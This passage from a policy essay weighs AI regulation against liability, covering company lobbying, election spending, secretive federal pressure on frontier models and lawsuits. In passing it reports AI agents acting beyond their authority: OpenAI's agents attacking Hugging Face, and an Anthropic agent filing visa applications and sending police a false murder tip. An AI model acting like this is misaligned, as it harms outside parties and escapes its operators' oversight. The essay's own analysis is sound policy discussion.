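Anthropic was the first large AI company to back SB 53, according to KQED. Anthropic (2025) wrote that it would rather have federal rules but that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on them. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, made an argument much like Smith's when it said SB 53 would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law and create "a level playing field".

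Anthropic supported some bills more than others. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark criticised New York's RAISE Act, saying its fines might endanger smaller companies, although the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the act when Governor Hochul signed it that December.

OpenAI's position has changed the most. In 2025 it warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety, and compared this to trying to win the space race under fifty sets of regulations (OpenAI, 2025). By July 2026 it was praising state laws as steps towards a national standard, an approach Lehane called "reverse federalism". That August, a few weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it asked California for more regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Nair reported that in September it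 endorsed four California bills, including those on independent risk assessments and auditors.

OpenAI has consistently wanted one set of rules, which explains most of its record. It opposed state laws while they threatened to differ and welcomed them once they started to match. This explanation is simpler than the alternatives, though OpenAI may have changed its mind after the attack, or decided that regulation was coming and it was better to help write it.

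### Where the money went

Lobbying totals are little guide to what a company wants, because American disclosure forms list the issues it raised but not which side it took. They do give an idea of who has influence. Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, and Alphabet spent $13.10 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. OpenAI spent just under $3 million. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's spending nearly tripled from a year earlier to $3.53 million and OpenAI's nearly doubled to $2.22 million, but Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million (Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic lobbied on AI safety standards, export controls and cybersecurity.

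Election spending is more revealing, because donors have to choose a side. Most of the money went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Its main opponent, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sludge (2026) reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million through its own groups.

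The campaign against Alex Bores is the clearest case of political spending at odds with a company's public position. OpenAI had welcomed his RAISE Act six months before the June primary, yet its president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund the campaign against him. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million on that campaign, by Stan's final count. Brockman's donations were personal, but that would probably do little to reassure a legislator considering a similar bill.

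Anthropic's money matched its public position better. Public First spent about $15 million backing Bores, so it is hard to accept the claim by Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI Action, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation" (quoted in the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*). Anthropic gave $20 million to a non-profit linked to Public First. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) noted that Anthropic had ruled out using these donations on elections, though a gift for other work can free a group's remaining funds for campaigning. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million directly to Public First's super PAC.

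The spending did not clearly win favorable policy. Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, had also campaigned on AI safety, and in November most of the Republicans backed by either network in close races lost. But a campaign like the one against Bores can also work by frightening other politicians, which election results would not show. The Campaign Legal Center, which counted more than $180 million in political giving by AI companies, executives and investors, objected to both sides' spending because it drowns out people who cannot afford to take part.

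### How to tell support from tactics

A self-interested argument can still be sound. In the race version of the worked example, a firm profits from a binding rule even though everything it says about the race is true. The presence of what Andreessen calls bootleggers does not show that the Baptists are wrong, nor do his own investments show that he is wrong about licensing. Whether competition lowers safety standards depends on how markets work, not on the motives of the people who raise the question.

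A company can sincerely want a law and still negotiate for a bad version of it. Its motives are therefore a good reason to read a bill's details closely, particularly those on which the company and the public want different things, such as the size of the penalties, who picks the auditor, which developers are exempt and whether states may pass stricter rules.

A company's endorsement of a law that requires what it already does is weak evidence of sincerity. Anthropic had published a safety framework two years before it endorsed SB 53, so the law required little change from it and put more pressure on developers that had none. But a company that sincerely wanted a common floor would also want those developers to catch up, so the endorsement is consistent with both sincerity and self-interest. It did carry some risk for Anthropic, since the state can now penalise the company for breaking its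 SB 53 framework even if nobody is hurt. Support for a duty that a company does not yet meet would be better evidence, especially if it came while the bill could still fail. OpenAI's endorsement of independent risk assessments is closer to this, although it came when the company badly needed to repair its reputation.

Companies' private lobbying would be more informative still, because they often praise a bill's aims in public while their lobbyists ask for changes that weaken it. Anthropic's letters on SB 1047 are unusually useful because anyone can compare the amendments it requested with the reasons it gave. If Congress required companies to disclose the amendments they seek and their position on each bill, outsiders could make the same comparison for every company.

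Supporters of the FRONTIER Act could propose a version that kept the outside verifiers, the penalties and the power to suspend models, but let states add stricter rules. This would test companies' motives more directly, because a company that mainly feared being undercut by careless rivals would still have good reason to support the bill, while one that mainly wanted to escape California's and New York's AI laws would not.

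## Could government regulation do more harm than good, and is liability an alternative?

A law can do harm even if no company has shaped it for its own benefit. Officials may write the wrong rules, or use their powers against companies they dislike. Some critics therefore prefer liability, which lets developers act first and makes them pay afterwards for any damage.

### What officials may get wrong

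The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners fail because the knowledge they need is scattered among many people and keeps changing. A regulator that told AI developers how to build their models would have a similar problem, since it would know far less about the models than the developers do. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, preferred voluntary testing. It cited Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, who suggested that developers share models with new capabilities with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few weeks before release. The center already tests models by agreement, so the plan would need no new law.

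But developers don't know everything that matters. The National Security Agency (NSA) presumably knows more than any AI company about how foreign states attack American networks, and OpenAI's leaders did not understand what their own agents were doing before the Hugging Face attack. Officials' ignorance is a good reason not to let them prescribe engineering methods, but a weaker reason to stop them from requiring tests and reading the results, which is how they would learn. Under a voluntary scheme, they would also learn nothing about developers that refuse to take part.

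Rules can also go out of date. The computing thresholds in state laws, for example, may become outdated as training gets more efficient. Tech Policy Press pointed out that developers can arrange their training to stay under a threshold, and that a little further training can change a model's capabilities without crossing the threshold. It recommended using computing power only as a first screen, adding tests for dangerous capabilities, and giving an authority the power to update the criteria.

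An early standard may also fix the wrong practice in place. In 2003 the National Institute of Standards and Technology published advice that encouraged complicated passwords and regular changes, and employers and websites widely adopted it. People responded with predictable tricks, such as adding a 1 to the old password, and in 2017 the agency reversed the advice. Bill Burr, who wrote it, said he regretted much of it. A statute would probably have been harder to correct than this guidance was. Legislators can reduce the danger by requiring a result or a plan and leaving the method open, as California did, but then the company decides much of what counts as enough.

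The economist Sam Peltzman found a different harm from regulation in medicine. After Congress required drug companies in 1962 to prove that new drugs worked, the number of new drugs fell from roughly 40 a year to 16. Patients who would have benefited from a missing drug rarely know it, so regulators hear few complaints about excessive caution. However, new drugs became rarer in other countries as well, so the law probably caused only part of the fall. A cautious American official had also recently kept thalidomide off the market while it was causing severe birth defects elsewhere. Peltzman's finding is a serious argument against requiring approval before release, but it hardly applies to SB 53, California's disclosure law, which doesn't hold back any model.

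The last of these objections is that regulation could help foreign rivals. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that American limits on releases could slow innovation at home and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. The White House's own arrangements add to this worry because, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported, they leave out open models, including advanced Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. If only American companies hold back, their restraint may be as futile as Smith feared a single company's would be.

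How much regulation helps foreign rivals depends on the rule. A developer can publish a safety framework and report incidents without delaying a launch, but it might lose its lead during a six-month halt. Some safety rules, such as requirements to secure model weights, even protect the lead, because a foreign rival that steals the weights doesn't have to train its own model. A country can also apply its rules to foreign models sold there, as the European Union does, though open models are harder to control.

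### Power without published rules

The usual remedy for rigid rules is to let officials adapt them, but officials can abuse that freedom. This objection would hold even if officials understood AI perfectly, and the events of June 2026 strengthened it.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It tells the NSA's director to use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise a licensing requirement.

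Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners' use of Fable 5, but Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone, perhaps because an online service can't easily check each user's nationality. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the department's decision apparently followed a report from Amazon that someone could get round a model's safeguards. The decision wasn't based on a formal test or an agreed threshold.

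| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes the export controls, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request |
| 1 July | Anthropic's two models return |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
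| Early August | Officials reportedly finish the voluntary framework but do not publish it |

In mid-October the framework was still secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. He works for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank whose earlier article, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argued that the steps together amounted to licensing. The White House has disputed this. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reposted CNBC report, quotes an official denying that the White House approves releases. Even so, a company that has just seen a rival lose two products may treat a government request much like an order.

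Informal pressure has some advantages over published rules. Officials can act within days, much faster than Congress can. A secret threshold is also harder for a developer to game. Even the Center for American Progress accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

A developer cannot plan around a standard it hasn't seen. If it formally agreed to a government request, it may also have nothing to challenge in court. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials are protecting the public or retaliating against the developer. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of the company's models, and Adam Thierer, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), thought the administration's first priority had become "taking down Anthropic". He may be wrong about the motive, but published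 criteria would have made the charge much easier to test.

This pressure also did not create a common minimum. Anthropic lost two models for 19 days while its competitors kept selling theirs. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that executives who had supported Trump's deregulation called the crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed. But Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argued that large companies with access to the White House could gain more from influencing officials' decisions than from a comprehensive law. The order does not define a "trusted partner", and one law firm soon advised companies to approach agencies early in the hope of becoming one.

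Published rules are better on most of these points if they come with limits on the officials who apply them. The Center for American Progress wanted Congress to permit temporary restrictions on models, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing of weights should carry free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. Those protections might resemble the ones the Supreme Court required for film censorship in 1965, when it held that a censor must decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and allow a prompt ruling by a judge.

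The James Madison Institute warned that any regulatory choke point would "inevitably become a tool of political power" for a later administration. That is a reason to write narrow powers, but the problem arose even without an AI law, when officials used export law as a choke point. A new statute could still make it worse if its safeguards were weak. For example, the FRONTIER Act would give the power to suspend models to the head of the department that acted against Anthropic, and even a provisional suspension could last more than twice as long as Anthropic's models were unavailable.

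### How liability works

Under a liability system, no official has to approve a model in advance. Someone who is harmed sues, and a court decides whether the company must pay. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) described two cases in which companies were held responsible for what their AI told people. A German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. Air Canada had to honour a discount its chatbot had promised, although the airline called the chatbot a separate legal entity. Schneier argued that if companies could blame their software, they would have a reason to replace accountable human workers with it.

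Under negligence, a developer pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay for any injury the animal causes.

In the made-up example below, an accident would cause $100 million in harm, and a court would consider three months of testing reasonable care. All amounts are in millions of dollars, and the last two columns include the cost of testing.

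| Testing before release | Cost of testing | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Developer's cost under negligence | Developer's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Three months | 2 | 4% | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Six months | 5 | 3% | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Three months of testing has the lowest total cost to society, 6, and is also the developer's cheapest choice under either rule. The rules differ in who bears the remaining expected harm of 4. Under negligence, the victims bear it because the developer was careful.

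The choice of rule affects whether the developer releases the product. If the product would earn 5 before these costs, the developer makes 3 under negligence and releases it. Under strict liability it would lose 1, so it wouldn't release it. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that a negligence rule can lead companies to do too much of a dangerous activity, even when they do it carefully. But if customers would gain another 3 from the product, its total value would be 8 and its total cost 6, so strict liability would block a worthwhile product.

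Strict liability also relies less on the court's knowledge. If a court wrongly required six months of testing, a developer under a negligence rule would do six months, spending an extra 3 to prevent 1 of expected harm. If the court required no testing, the developer would do none. Under strict liability, it would choose three months in both cases, because it pays for the harm either way. This is the best response to Hayek's problem that liability offers, since the company that knows most about the risk has a reason to use that knowledge.

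Kahn saw support for strict liability growing after a series of incidents with AI agents, but warned that it might not work. Strict liability could curtail open-source development, presumably because people who give a model away earn nothing from its use that could pay for the harm. It might also push AI companies into their customers' businesses, since a developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to run the service itself.

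### Where liability fails

Liability for $100 million of harm does little to deter a company that has only $25 million. Under strict liability, skipping the tests in the example would give the developer a 10% chance of losing $25 million, an expected cost of $2.5 million. Three months of testing would cost $2 million and leave a 4% chance of losing $25 million, for a total expected cost of $3 million, so the developer would skip the tests. Negligence works slightly better, because a careful developer pays only the $2 million for testing. If the company had only $15 million, it would skip the tests under both rules, because the expected cost of skipping them would fall to $1.5 million.

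The largest developers could pay for most ordinary accidents, but none could pay for a pandemic that a model had helped someone start. A small developer might be unable to pay for even much smaller harms. Compulsory insurance can help. The Price-Anderson Act requires American nuclear operators to carry liability insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together, the insurance and the fund provide about $16 billion. But the act also caps what the industry owes, and Congress still thought nuclear plants needed safety rules as well as insurance.

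Victims may also be unable to prove what caused their loss. A hospital hit by a cyberattack may never find out whether the attacker used AI, or whose AI it was. Developers may know about harm long before the victims do. Kahn described an Anthropic agent that had filled in US visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The company told the authorities months later, apparently because it had only just found the incidents in its records. The White House then ordered frontier developers to disclose known incidents of this kind immediately, which Kahn considered the closest the administration had come to a mandate.

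Proving that a product caused harm is difficult even when everyone knows it was involved. The widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the attacker plan it. A court may have to decide how much the chatbot contributed to a crime that another person chose to commit. OpenAI has also invoked freedom of speech, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow disputes that defence.

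Court cases are also slow, and a developer may release several new models before a court rules on the first. Damages paid years later can make up for some losses, but not for a disaster that a timely order would have prevented.

### The suits against OpenAI

On 29 September, a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not. The non-profit's founder, Tyler Whitmer, suggested that there were structural reasons for Hugging Face's inaction but did not say what they were. One may be that OpenAI is its customer.

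The non-profit had to show that it had itself been injured. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), it said its staff had diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public. It wants a court order instead of damages, and it relies on two California laws. One prohibits knowingly accessing computers without permission. The other, in force since January, stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm".

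The second law removes one excuse but does not create strict liability. The plaintiff must still show that OpenAI acted "knowingly", and OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that its own agents were responsible. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reported the plaintiff's claim that OpenAI's staff or officers had acted with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". The warnings that staff saw in May and June make this claim more plausible. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit.

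The complaint also objected to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to prioritise cyber defence. The plaintiff argued that OpenAI was leaving others to pay for its unsafe decisions. This is the externality argument made in a lawsuit, though a judge may doubt that a few dozen hours of staff time give this plaintiff the right to make it.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June, claiming negligence, strict liability, deceptive practices and public nuisance. The state wants damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). On 28 September Uthmeier also requested a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, as Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reported.

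A judge who granted this request would be acting much like a regulator, but for only one company. The judge would have to decide what adequate guardrails are, with far less technical help than an agency has, and OpenAI's competitors could carry on as before. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". That reply is convenient for OpenAI, but it is also Smith's argument for a common floor.

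The suit has moved slowly. Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, reported in September that a federal judge had returned the case to state court, where it started. By early December the court seemed not to have ruled on the injunction, which Digital Policy Alert, a technology policy tracker, lists as under deliberation.

### Europe's missing directive

The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022. It aimed to make claims easier to prove by allowing courts to order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, to presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after governments and members of the European Parliament failed to agree on it.

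The incidents of 2026 reopened the debate. In the podcast transcript *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, saw gaps in the law and worried that experiments by large AI companies could harm people and businesses that lacked full legal protection. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, replied that the AI Act was enough. Her officials have begun using the act to request information about safety practices from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, among others.

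Europe will still have some strict liability for AI. A revised product liability directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defects, even if they were not careless. It also helps claimants with evidence in technically complex cases. But only individuals can claim, and the product must have reached the market or entered service. A company like Hugging Face, attacked by agents in an internal test, would probably have to rely on other law. The members of the Parliament therefore seem right that there is a gap. The AI Act's fines would not fill it because they do not compensate victims.

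### Do courts need a minimum standard?

Courts can define reasonable care without a statute. In 1928 two American tugboats lost their barges in a storm. They had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and most other tugs did not carry radios either. The courts still held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1932 that a whole industry may lag in adopting available precautions, so following its custom is not always enough. An AI developer could likewise be held liable for skipping a test, even if every rival skipped it too.

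But a judge can much more easily work out what a radio would have done than how many months of testing a frontier model needs. The ruling also came four years after the storm. With a written minimum, companies know in advance what they must do, and courts have a starting point. In many American states, breaking a safety law can establish negligence if the violation leads to the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. Obeying the law does not usually prove that a company was careful, so companies still have a reason to do more than the minimum.

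Under strict liability, courts don't have to define reasonable care, but victims must be able to trace the harm to a defendant who can pay for it. Shavell compared liability with regulation on similar grounds in 1984. Liability works better when companies know much more than officials about the risk, and it costs less to run because courts act only after harm. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a suit. Frontier AI companies do know much more than officials about the risk, which favors liability, but for the worst risks they could not pay for the harm and would probably escape a suit, which favors regulation.

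Liability therefore works well for false search summaries and broken promises by chatbots, where the victim is known and the loss is affordable. It cannot replace a regulatory minimum for catastrophic risks. The two also support each other, because incident reports and published test results would give victims evidence they now struggle to get.

Legislators could undo this benefit by treating compliance with a weak minimum as a complete defence. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed shielding developers who published certain documents about their models from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI. In the worked example, a developer with complete protection of this kind would have no financial reason to test. It would publish the documents, save the $2 million and leave victims to bear all $10 million of the expected harm.
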